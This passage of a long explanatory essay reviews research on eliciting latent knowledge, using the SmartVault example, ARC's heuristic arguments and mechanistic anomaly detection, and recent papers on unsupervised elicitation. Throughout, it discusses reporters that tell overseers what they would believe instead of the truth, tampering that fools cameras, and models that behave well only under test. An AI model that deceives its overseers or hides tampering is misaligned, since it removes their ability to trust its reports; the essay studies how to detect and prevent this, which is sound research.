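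Irving had come to a similar view in January 2021. He thought no one believed that a wall of text was the right form for z, and he wanted a network that produces statements when asked. Whether a statement about huskies is true depends on what its words mean, so people would also need to question the network about "husky" and "fluffy". People may then have no separate object to read, because the lessons are stored in the weights of the network that answers the questions. Irving called "z-is-weights" a likely endpoint.

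People can't judge the plausibility of billions of numbers, so they would need annotations or some other way to interpret them. The proposal then comes close to Microscope AI, in which people study a trained network and use what they learn without running it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* asks whether imitative generalisation just reduces to Microscope AI. It would still differ in that developers would search directly for a network that people can understand, and would test its annotations by whether people can use them to predict the data.

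Irving had also suspected that the proposal would reduce to debate with cross-examination, but changed his mind while writing. He gives an example from economics, though he hasn't verified its details. Suppose a government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A model could recommend both policies in separate debates, and neither judge would see a contradiction. Estimating the probability of z as a whole would require a procedure that checks for such conflicts across everything the model might output. Hubinger suggested the simpler remedy of letting debaters cite the answer the model would have given to a different question before it saw the current one.

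Christiano proposed a narrower use for the human prior. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021), he described a version in which the network is only a model of how the world behaves, and people judge the translations between this world model and their own concepts. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* (2021), he suggested applying the method to a map from the AI system's concepts to human ones. Such a map might group small parts into the objects people recognise, or sort plants into trees and other kinds. Christiano thought it particularly plausible that people could read at least part of the map, because it ends in concepts they already have. They would then have to assess the map, but could leave the rest of the network opaque.

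In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving said he still saw no way to convey a network's statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption. He thought safety would then require either that what the simplification leaves out be small enough for the available safety margins, or that developers find a way to make the model act only on the knowledge that people can interpret.

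## Eliciting latent knowledge without a checkable argument

Imitative generalisation requires people to understand what a network has learned, at least well enough to judge whether it is plausible. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues want the model to answer a supervisor's plain question according to what it knows, without the supervisor having to follow its reasons. A radiologist supervised this way would only have to say truthfully whether she thinks the grey patch is dangerous. Since nobody can check such an answer step by step, any reason to trust it has to come from how developers trained the model.

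### A predictor, a planner and a reporter

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts camera footage, and its planner searches for actions whose footage people would approve of. Christiano and colleagues add a third part, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

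The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people understand. Developers let a weak AI system operate the vault, so that any tampering it attempts is clumsy enough to spot. People label these cases, and the reporter learns to match the labels. Developers hope it will also answer honestly about plans that people can't follow. This is reasonable because the predictor has already predicted what will happen, and reporting that prediction may be the most natural way to answer.

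A solution must not make the predictor much slower or less accurate, and adding the reporter must require only slightly more training resources. The reporter must also never give an answer when it unambiguously knows a better one. Christiano and colleagues want a method that meets these requirements however training shapes the model's internals. They look for one by playing a game on paper, in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it produces a dishonest reporter. One coherent counterexample is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely. They set this standard because a method that works on human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists at about 50%. A counterexample shows that a method could fail, but gives little evidence of how often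 it would.

### Two reporters with the same score

The main counterexample uses Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which others. Given the values of some variables, the network gives probabilities for the rest. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with such a network, but with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in the room. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

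One possible reporter, the direct translator, goes through the predictor's points, finds the one that contains the diamond, and sets the human's variable to match. The other, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor and works out what a human who saw them would conclude.

The human's estimate of the risk can be far from the predictor's, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a human thinks that 1% of plans end in theft, that the camera always shows the diamond when it is safe, and that a thief could fake this footage one time in 1,000. After seeing footage of a safe diamond, the human would put the chance of theft at about 1 in 99,000. The predictor has the information that this plan disables the camera and lets the thief in, so its variables may make theft almost certain, but the human simulator still answers that the diamond is safe.

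None of this shows up in training:

| What happens | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door shuts before the thief gets in | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The thief carries the diamond past the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief visibly covers the camera and takes the diamond | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| The thief swaps in a fake that no human could detect | No reliable label | Gone | Safe |

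If all the labels are correct, the direct translator and the human simulator both get every labelled question right, so training on the labels favours neither. If people mislabel some questions, training favours the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. With 50 wrong labels among 10,000 questions, the direct translator loses points on those 50, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and loses none.

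Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. The engineer is right about all the code used in training but would miss some subtle faults in other code. The model can therefore perform perfectly in training either by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting the engineer's verdict. The two strategies give different answers only when code has a fault the engineer would miss.

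Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will simulate the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that doesn't favour one capable model over another may still produce a simulator. The second result gives no probability for this, and it doesn't rule out methods that favour honest models, for example by looking at the models' internal structure. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and the humans use the same variables, so the difficulty would exist even if the model's concepts were entirely familiar.

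### Helping people understand more

If people can't label the hard cases, one remedy is to help them label more. Christiano and colleagues first consider having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those, and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator can label this case correctly, and a reporter that imitates the observer will get it wrong.

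But a reporter could imitate a more thorough observer who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would then match the operator's labels without using any of the predictor's knowledge that goes beyond human understanding. The reporter would fail later, when the vault's planner found an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The next remedy is to give people new knowledge. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, and developers could use debate or amplification to keep the assistants honest. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that both methods work as well as anyone could hope. Their counterexample is that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, may learn some things far more efficiently than science does. They compare a future version of AlphaFold with a model that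 can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second model might take much more computation to train. In that case, assistants that could teach people everything the SmartVault's predictor has learned might need much more computation than the predictor itself.

A developer with a limited budget would then solve only part of the problem. The reporter could learn to output what the best-informed humans would believe, given all the science the budget can fund. Its answers would match every label, but it would still miss an attack that depended on something beyond that science.

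This objection holds even if every fact about the transistors has a locally checkable justification, because finding those justifications could take too much work. The factored cognition hypothesis could therefore be true but of no use to a developer who has to stay competitive.

The third remedy, imitative generalisation, searches for changes to people's own Bayesian network, and people then use the changed network to label cases. This could give them concepts that ordinary science would take far too long to reach, but the changed network may no longer contain their old concepts.

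### When the diamond drops out of the model

The network that predicts footage best may have no variable for diamonds or robbers. People hope to keep these concepts while learning about transistors, but someone who adopted the network's model of the world could predict every pixel and still not know how to use it to tell whether the diamond was there.

The central problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is ontology mismatch, which requires learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The standard example is a model that represents the world as atoms while people think in terms of solid objects. A model's concepts could also be coarser than human ones. It might forecast politics using principles about how ideas spread, without representing the beliefs of individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about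 messier cases, in which the model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than people's and might not look like concepts to a person. They also consider it possible that models mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to identify.

A model whose concepts don't match a human's may still be able to tell where the diamond is. A physicist who describes the world as vibrating fields can still find her keys, and a capable model could presumably translate its concepts just as easily if training rewarded this. But predicting the human's answer earns the same reward and may be simpler, so training could produce a model that does that instead.

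People could also study the finished network. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving a program that simulates our universe, along with a machine to run it on. Working out the universe's laws from scratch might take people tens of thousands of years. With the program, they could watch it produce footage of themselves walking around, and within a few years they might find which parts of it correspond to tables and people. The right correspondence might be obvious once they had found it. But nobody has described how to recognise it in an arbitrary network, and without such a description people have no basis for rewarding a reporter.

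The mismatch may be only part of the problem, because a predictor could also contain learned procedures that pursue goals or do their own learning. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether finding the right map was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Making dishonesty expensive

If labels can't separate the two reporters, training can still favour the one with a better internal structure. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that developers could add to the training score:

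| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | How the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated reporters | A translator needs definitions of human concepts, while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. | If the predictor is large enough, translating its concepts takes more description than modelling a human. |
| Slow reporters | A translator can reuse the predictor's work, while a simulator has to infer everything again. | The training questions may be easy for a simulator, while a translator may have to consult a large part of a network with 10^13 variables. |
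| Reporters that rely on late stages of the prediction | The predictor works out that the diamond is gone before it works out the final footage. | It may be clear that the human will be fooled before it is clear that a theft will happen. |
| Reporters that would work with many predictors | A translator fits one predictor, while a simulator needs only the footage. | A simulator can check for the expected predictor and talk nonsense if it finds a different one. |
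| Inconsistent answers to similar cases | A simulator reports tampering only where a human could see it. | A simulator can learn to pass whatever consistency checks humans apply. |

Some of these penalties come close to working, as the third shows. Suppose a thief takes the diamond in minute 5 and hides the theft behind a painted screen, which rips in minute 60. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed minute 5, but a human simulator needs the prediction for minute 60 to determine whether the human will notice. However, a more careful thief might first make sure that the camera will show a diamond whatever happens, and only then decide whether to steal it, in which case the simulator could answer before the honest reporter.

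No single penalty works in every case. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about limits on computation than about the earlier remedies, because they couldn't rule out a set of questions on which honest answers take much less computation. They thought it would be valuable if the reporter that used the least computation had to learn the translation for its own purposes, even if it didn't always use it to answer, because developers might then be able to extract the translation.

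### A question people can ask

The proposal doesn't need a locally checkable justification, but it does require that people already understand the question and that a true translation exists from the model's concepts into theirs. Christiano and colleagues say they can't specify exactly what the translation should do, or even why one should be expected to exist. Their intuition is that the model's network and the human's both predict well because both correspond to reality, so it should be possible to translate between them by way of the world they describe.

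"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the term "narrow elicitation" for the restriction to questions that people already understand. For example, a model that attributes flu to viruses would not have to teach virology to people who think bad air causes it. The right answer must also be clear to anyone who understood what had happened.

Even this restricted version can require some care. Suppose a physicist's model describes a chair as a pattern in constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If nothing unusual has happened, the model should say yes, although it has no variable for "the same chair". If somebody swapped the chair at 7:05 for one chosen to look identical, the answer should change, because the chair now looks the same for a different reason. Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know whether things look normal for the normal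 reasons. (Mechanistic anomaly detection, a later line of work, tries to detect the abnormal reasons directly.)

Christiano and colleagues think such questions may be enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people alive and free to think, people can leave harder questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. This also assumes that no important danger lies outside the questions people can already ask. Christiano and colleagues accept that a reporter might treat tiny machines in someone's brain as chance if the machines affected only choices that would look random anyway.

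In an online exchange with Alex Ray, Christiano explained how this differs from debate. Ray had understood the hidden knowledge in the SmartVault to be something a human could follow once it was pointed out. Christiano thought it was closer to the kind of knowledge that debate can't handle. A convincing case that the diamond is safe would have to show that the predictor's network describes reality well and that it implies the diamond is safe. But the only justification for the network may be that it predicts well.

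He considered cases where a human's verdict depends on a fragment short enough to read, taken from an exponentially larger computation. There may be no short proof that this is the right fragment, and a different one might lead the human to the opposite verdict. In a debate, each side could present the fragment that supports its own answer. In Christiano's version, the human chooses what to ask about, and the model has to report what that part of the computation contained instead of making something up. The human learns whether the diamond is on the pedestal without seeing a proof that this was the right thing to ask.

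Another reader suggested testing this in Go by training AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, to answer questions about positions. Christiano agreed that this would capture much of the problem if the people asking were much worse at judging positions than the program's own intuitive evaluation, and he suggested using amateurs. They would need to know something about Go, because the program may have learned nothing that would make sense to a person who doesn't. The program would report facts about the board rather than explain why it chose a move. Debate or amplification could settle many of these questions with enough computation, and he considered those methods fair to use until somebody found a case where they failed. A case where the program's intuitive evaluation was right but amateurs couldn't settle a debate about it would already be informative.

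The proposal drops the first of the three conditions, and the second matters little because there is no argument to check for errors. The third becomes harder to meet, because a judge in a debate hears at least some of the reasoning, while someone who asks a reporter about the diamond hears only "yes" or "no". They can know when to rely on the answer only if they have good reason to think that training produced a direct translator.

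### Is cost a real objection?

One critic reread *Eliciting latent knowledge* expecting to find a fundamental flaw in debate and amplification, but found only the objection that they might need too much computation. In the SmartVault example, this seems easy to fix. The owner can pay for enough computation to let the reporter keep up with the planner, or can have models debate each plan before carrying it out. Even if a vault supervised by debate costs five times as much, it is a better purchase than a cheaper one that loses the diamond. The critic took this as a reason to be more optimistic about both methods.

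The critic also acknowledged that cost might matter much more outside the story, where a company that paid five times as much to train its models could fall behind one that didn't. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about refusing to build systems whose plans nobody understands. If such systems work very well, someone will have a strong incentive to build them anyway.

Another reader asked whether unlimited computation would solve the problem. One respondent guessed that it would not, though the counterexamples become less clear. Developers would still have limited training data and no agreed way of collecting it. An HCH tree might never work out all the relevant science, however long its people think, and it might come to be dominated by reasoning processes that pursue their own goals.

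The strength of the cost objection depends on the size of the extra cost. Governments or careful companies might pay five times as much, and might agree among themselves to do so, but a millionfold increase would rule the method out for everyone. Christiano and colleagues say only that a large factor is plausible, and they allow that someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn, at a comparable cost, anything that gradient descent can. Neither they nor the critic provides a measurement of the extra cost.

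### Automating science or reading the network

Another critic, arguing from logic, claimed that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge turns into one of two other projects. Suppose developers train a translator that maps words onto parts of the predictor, and reward it whenever its answers agree with a human teacher's. Any mapping that makes the teacher's statements come out true would earn the reward, even one that attaches "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs. Logicians have long known that a consistent set of sentences can be true under many interpretations, and agreement with the teacher doesn't single out the intended one.

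To reward answers for being true about the world, developers would need to know which answers are true in hard cases. They would have to automate science to know that, and would then have little need for the predictor. The critic preferred a reporter that states the predictor's beliefs, whether or not they are correct. Experts in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, would work out what parts of the predictor mean, and the reporter would be trained to extend their methods. Following each concept from when it first appears in training would help, much as historians can trace the name "Neptune" to the planet's naming in 1846.

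The argument correctly separates truth from belief, as do Friedl and colleagues, who define honesty as giving the answer the model considers most probable. Their theorem also shows why labels from interpretability experts wouldn't be enough alone. A reporter trained on them could learn to predict what the experts would say, including their mistakes. The critic accepted that the reporter would copy systematic errors, but thought its answers would at least have to depend on the predictor's structure.

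The critic also worried about distinctions that people don't yet make. In 1763, nobody knew that "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If a plan turned one into the other, a reporter would still answer yes when asked whether the jade was in the vault, even if people would later have cared about the difference. The critic wanted the reporter to warn that its answer left something out. Narrow elicitation doesn't require such a warning, and Christiano and colleagues would accept the answer as long as the change didn't threaten people's ability to learn about jade later.

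Interpretability might supply the information that labels can't, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* also allows solutions in which no person interprets the network, such as a penalty that is lowest when the model answers honestly. The problem would reduce to interpretability only if every solution of that kind failed.

### Reading answers out of language models

Experiments on language models have mostly tested whether a model contains correct answers that its outputs don't reveal. In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for such answers without labels, using a method called contrast-consistent search. It compares a network's internal activity for a statement and its negation. Because the two can't both be true, the method searches for a direction in that activity along which they have opposite values. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites the directions they found as evidence that models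 often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. It also cites a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that larger models do this better.

A search for consistency could find the human simulator's answer inside the network instead of the direct translator's, because what a human would believe reverses when a statement is negated, just as its truth does. For example, a human who would believe that the diamond is safe would not believe that it is gone.

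Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested how well such methods hold up. They covered methods that use no labels and methods that train on easy questions in the hope of getting hard ones right, which is also the basic plan for the SmartVault's reporter. Both kinds had improved accuracy on many tasks. But Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets are too kind in three ways, so they built sets that lacked each advantage:

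| What the usual test sets have | How the SmartVault could differ |
|---|---|
| No feature stands out more than truth. | What a human would believe may stand out more. |
| The training examples are balanced. | Undetectable thefts may be very rare among the plans. |
| The model can give every example a well-defined answer. | The predictor may not know how some plans end. |

No method reliably did well on any of the three challenges. Combining several methods, or adding easy labelled questions to a method without labels, recovered only part of the lost performance. Good scores on the usual test sets are therefore weak evidence that a method would work on the SmartVault. The result doesn't show that the models lacked the knowledge or that it can't be read out.

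In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers found that they could recover the word both with black-box methods, which use only the model's outputs, and with interpretability tools such as the logit lens, which shows which words a network's intermediate layers point towards.

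This is a cleaner test than most because the experimenters know exactly what the model is hiding. Audits for hidden objectives apply the same idea to a model's goals. But a secret word is much easier to find than an undetectable theft. The model's answers contain hints about the word, which is presumably why questioning from outside was enough, and people already know the word. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can recover a concept they share with the model, but it does not test ontology mismatch.

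Long reasoning may be another weak point. According to *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026), methods such as contrastive consistency search struggle with complex multi-step reasoning. The paper proposes extracting hidden knowledge with interpretability tools, which researchers had mainly used to understand behaviour. If this criticism is right, current methods are least dependable for knowledge that involves multi-step reasoning, where debate and amplification have the most to offer because people can check the steps.

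The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* changes how the model is trained instead of reading the network afterwards. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight is, across a range from weak to strong. In use, they ask for the answers an ideal evaluator would want. They hope the model learns how answers change as evaluators become better informed, and extrapolates beyond any evaluator who took part in training. In the SmartVault example, a model that extrapolates to an ever more careful human would check all 100 software weaknesses but still miss the attack through the transistors. To catch that attack, the model would have to understand an ideal evaluator as someone who knows what the predictor knows.

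## Formal explanations that no human needs to understand

Labels can't distinguish an honest reporter from one that predicts what people will believe, and people may be unable to find the answer in the network themselves. Since 2022, ARC has looked for a method that doesn't require people to interpret the network. One algorithm would produce a formal explanation of the network's behaviour, and another would use it to estimate what the network will do in untested cases, so people wouldn't have to check any of the explanation's steps. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

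### Presuming independence, then correcting

ARC relies on heuristic arguments because it doesn't expect to prove much about a large network. These arguments estimate a quantity from the structure of a computation and may need revision. A common starting point is to presume that two parts of the computation are unrelated until an argument shows that they aren't.

Suppose a circuit has three input bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One part outputs 1 only when a and b are both 1, and another outputs 1 only when b and c are both 1. Each part outputs 1 a quarter of the time, and we want to know how often their outputs agree.

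If the two parts were independent, both would output 1 with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and both would output 0 with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The first estimate is therefore 10/16, or 62.5%.

But both parts use b. They both output 1 when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8 instead of 1/16. The extra 1/16 is the covariance of the two outputs, and it raises the chance that both output 0 by the same amount. The corrected estimate is 10/16 + 2 × 1/16 = 12/16, or 75%. Listing the eight possible inputs confirms that this is exact. Nobody could list all the inputs to a large circuit, and someone might later point out another connection that changes the estimate again.

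ARC now usually calls the result a mechanistic estimate, although it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher, gives a working rule that unseen behaviour should never be assumed to resemble observed behaviour. Suppose a simple heuristic argument puts a network's average output at 0, and then a hundred tested inputs all give 1. Based on the sample alone, the average would seem to be close to 1. A mechanistic estimate counts the hundred known cases but keeps the estimate for all other inputs at 0 until there is a structural reason to change it. This strictness matters because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass any number of them.

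Structure can also reveal events too rare to find by testing. In an example from ARC, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a one in a million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate the probability of a catastrophe as 10^−18 after about three million samples, instead of the roughly 10^18 they would otherwise need.

### Does the diamond look safe for the normal reason?

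ARC first wanted such explanations for mechanistic anomaly detection, which checks whether a familiar output has an unfamiliar cause. In a 2023 interview with Filan, Mark Xu discussed the hope that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would make it possible to define these anomalies mathematically. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) applies the idea to the guarded diamond:

1. Developers collect cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera and really is safe.
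2. An algorithm finds an explanation of why the predictor so often predicts a safe-looking picture in these cases.
3. For a new plan that also leads to a safe-looking picture, the algorithm works out how much of the prediction this explanation accounts for.
4. If it accounts for too little, the system flags the plan.

In the trusted cases, the picture stays the same because the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. If a thief tampers with the camera, the picture no longer depends on that light. If the thief swaps in a fake, the picture stays the same because the thief studied the diamond and copied its appearance. The normal explanation fails in both cases, even if every pixel is as expected. This method looks for unusual processing inside the model, rather than for unusual inputs as ordinary anomaly detection does.

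The trusted cases may include some tampering that nobody noticed, and a full explanation would then cover tampering too. ARC's answer doesn't require anyone to know which reasons are bad. Suppose the explanation breaks down like this (the numbers are invented):

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of trusted cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The lock stops a thief | 9.5% |
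| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% |

Developers need only be confident that bad reasons make up at most 1% of these cases. The algorithm can then drop any reasons as long as the rest still cover at least 99% of the cases, so it can drop tampering but not the lock. For each new plan, it drops the reasons whose removal would leave the new picture least explained. A plan therefore fails if it relies on tampering and passes if it relies on the lock, which the algorithm can't drop.

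A harmless but rare reason would also fail, as would a clever new defence that never came up in the trusted cases. Finding such defences may be what the owner wants from the AI system. Vaniver objected, in a comment on Christiano's post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, that the typical important case looks more like "wanting to do things for unusual reasons".

ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. That remains true if a new defence protects the diamond, but if a thief fakes both readings, they agree for a different reason. The algorithm could therefore accept a new way of keeping the diamond safe, while still requiring that the readings agree because the diamond is there.

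ARC thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but put it aside until it knew more about explanations in general. According to the 2026 overview, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

### Why there should be an explanation at all

The plan works only if the behaviours that matter have explanations. ARC believes they do, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. Under this principle, if a computation does something that would be extremely unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, there must be a structural reason for it. ARC connects the idea to a paper by the mathematician Timothy Gowers on why mathematicians sometimes think unproved statements are likely to be true.

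For example, a reversible circuit with five wires can rearrange its 32 possible inputs in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways. If a circuit that looks random returns every input unchanged, luck is an implausible explanation. Perhaps the second half of the circuit undoes the first.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations. He argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually understood essentially every surprising phenomenon of this kind. But people found most of those phenomena by hand, and language models are far more complicated. He notes that nobody can work out how often GPT-5.6 will solve randomly generated mathematics problems by examining its internals.

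### Counting bits of surprise

Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding the surprise of everything it relies on to the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. A result with a probability of one in 2^*k* adds *k* bits. This penalises explanations that list so many special facts that they are as surprising as the behaviour they explain.

With no explanation, the circuit that returns every input unchanged has about 118 bits of surprise. Suppose it has 20 gates, each of one of eight kinds, and each gate in the second half undoes its counterpart in the first. The chance of ten such matches is one in 8^10, or 2^30, so the explanation uses 30 bits and leaves no surprise unexplained. Finding such a circuit by random trial would take about 2^30 attempts, which is also 30 bits of selection. ARC counts a model as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the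 amount of selection used to find the model.

ARC's *AlgZoo* applies this to a network with ten parameters (adjustable numbers). The network receives two numbers and has to say which is smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its behaviour depends on six regions of possible inputs, in each of which it compares the two numbers using a different pair of weightings:

| What the explanation checks | Surprise in bits |
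|---|---|
| Whether each of the ten parameters is positive or negative, and whether four of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which weighting is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the two weightings match to within one part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions | 22 |

The total is about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection in training. A handful of calculations also gives the error rate, which would otherwise take tens of thousands of samples to estimate.

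This becomes much harder with slightly larger networks. ARC thinks it more or less understands a related network with 32 parameters, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. Another network has 432 parameters and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Researchers worked out roughly what 5 of its 16 hidden neurons do. One of them tracks the largest number up to the step before last. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate out in this way. ARC has no estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling. In August 2026, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone.

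### As cheap as training

An explanation that takes a million times as much computing as training would be useless in practice. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* presents Christiano's argument that explanations could take much less computing than that.

The simplest version assumes that the explanation is no bigger than the model. If a model has 175 billion parameters, some explanation of why it associates "happy" with "smile" might also fit into 175 billion parameters. An exhaustive search would then find the explanation at least as quickly as it found the model. If training improves the model by small changes, each change to the explanation should be no larger than the change to the model. Christiano thinks it plausible that the argument extends to gradient descent.

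But some explanations are bigger than what they explain. In the game of life, cells on a grid live or die according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write down. A correlation between two distant cells may be due to a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid, or to a complicated pattern of 250 cells that takes more bits to describe than the rules do. Christiano replies that a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it turns up often in random grids. A search that uses as much computation as the model uses to simulate random grids should therefore find gliders about as quickly as they appear. His revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it.

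Prime numbers provide another test case. Some quick tests for primes accept every prime but also a few composite numbers. For example, 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, but it passes a well-known test for every base that shares no factor with it. Mathematicians have since found better tests that reject these composites. Christiano wants to know whether an algorithm could make that kind of improvement without a mathematician's insight.

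Christiano thought that if no efficient method can separate the cases, the problem is deeper than finding explanations. Developers couldn't train a reporter to tell real safety from tampering, even with perfect labels for every plan. In "a deep sense", the model wouldn't know that it was tampering, so there would be nothing to elicit. Christiano had neither a strong argument that separation is always possible nor a convincing counterexample. He thought the research would produce useful results even if it failed, including a precise goal for interpretability research and clear examples of what makes explanation hard.

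Another threat comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would not reveal how it works. So ARC wants to watch training and record structure as it forms. ARC conjectures that an algorithm could build the explanation alongside the model in about the time training takes. This would double the computation, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

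In 2026, Christiano still put the chance that finding explanations is feasible at "less than 50-50". He called this a bet on how the effort needed to explain a phenomenon grows compared with the effort needed to find it. When a commenter said it sounded like a bet on P=NP, Christiano replied that the bet might well fail but wasn't really related to P=NP.

### Competing with random samples

In 2025, ARC adopted a more concrete goal than full understanding. According to its matching sampling principle, a mechanistic estimate that has suitable information about a model's structure can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. If this held even in the worst cases, ARC would expect mechanistic estimates to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure for the estimates to use.

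By late 2025, ARC had reported methods that were competitive with sampling on several random mathematical problems, such as estimating how much of a high-dimensional sphere satisfies a set of random constraints. It had also made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second layer had been trained.

The clearest results are in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). MLPs are simple networks that pass numbers through a series of layers. The paper presents a method for estimating the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any input. Starting from the distribution of inputs, the method calculates the averages, variances and correlations of the neurons in each layer in turn. More detailed versions also track how groups of three or four neurons vary together.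 Under some mathematical assumptions, the paper proves that the best version is more efficient than sampling for networks of any fixed depth, once the layers are wide enough.

In networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

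The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples need, its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for events this rare, because the samples will probably not include one. Training against such estimates might therefore teach a model to avoid a disaster that never happened during training. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

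These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the method often has a longer running time than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code. It also describes random networks as part of the "base case" of a proof by induction, and the harder step to trained networks has yet to be done. A random network has learned nothing, so these results don't show that anyone can explain what a trained model knows. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, reports that methods using a language model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs, but this is far from explaining why a model behaves as it does.

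### Facts that have no explanation inside the model

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 doubts that the full plan is viable. One of his objections concerns facts that a model picks up from its data. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because people do, and nothing inside the network explains why, so the explanation has to treat this as a brute fact. But if it also treats "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as a brute fact, it can't reveal a model that is only pretending. Explaining too much is also a problem. A model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two, and an algorithm that tried to derive both from gravity could use up its resources on physics the model never learned.

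ARC had changed its position by 2026. It now wants to explain everything about the computation and to accept without explanation only facts about the data, preferring simple ones. The claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so it shouldn't qualify. The 2026 overview adds that learning from samples is safer for facts about the world than for facts about the model, because the model, unlike the world, may have been shaped by training to fool people. ARC has done little work on this part of the plan.

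The former researcher also points out that people explain much of the world by what others are trying to do. For example, shops have food because their staff want to stock the shelves and know how. A similar explanation for the diamond would be that a capable AI system wants the camera to show a diamond. This explanation holds whether the system guards the diamond or fakes the footage. When he left ARC, he did not know how much of this kind of explanation it could allow.

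A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that even a complete account of a network's computation can't show whether the network did what someone wanted, because that depends on people and circumstances outside it. Another commenter asked what would ensure that a property keeps its intended meaning when ARC turns an explanation into a training score. Christiano answered that ARC is now explaining computations, where the meaning is precisely defined, but will later have to identify things with no good definition, such as the diamond itself, as the cause of patterns people observe. He has some ideas for doing this but says they are "far from a complete story".

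### What has to exist when nobody reads it

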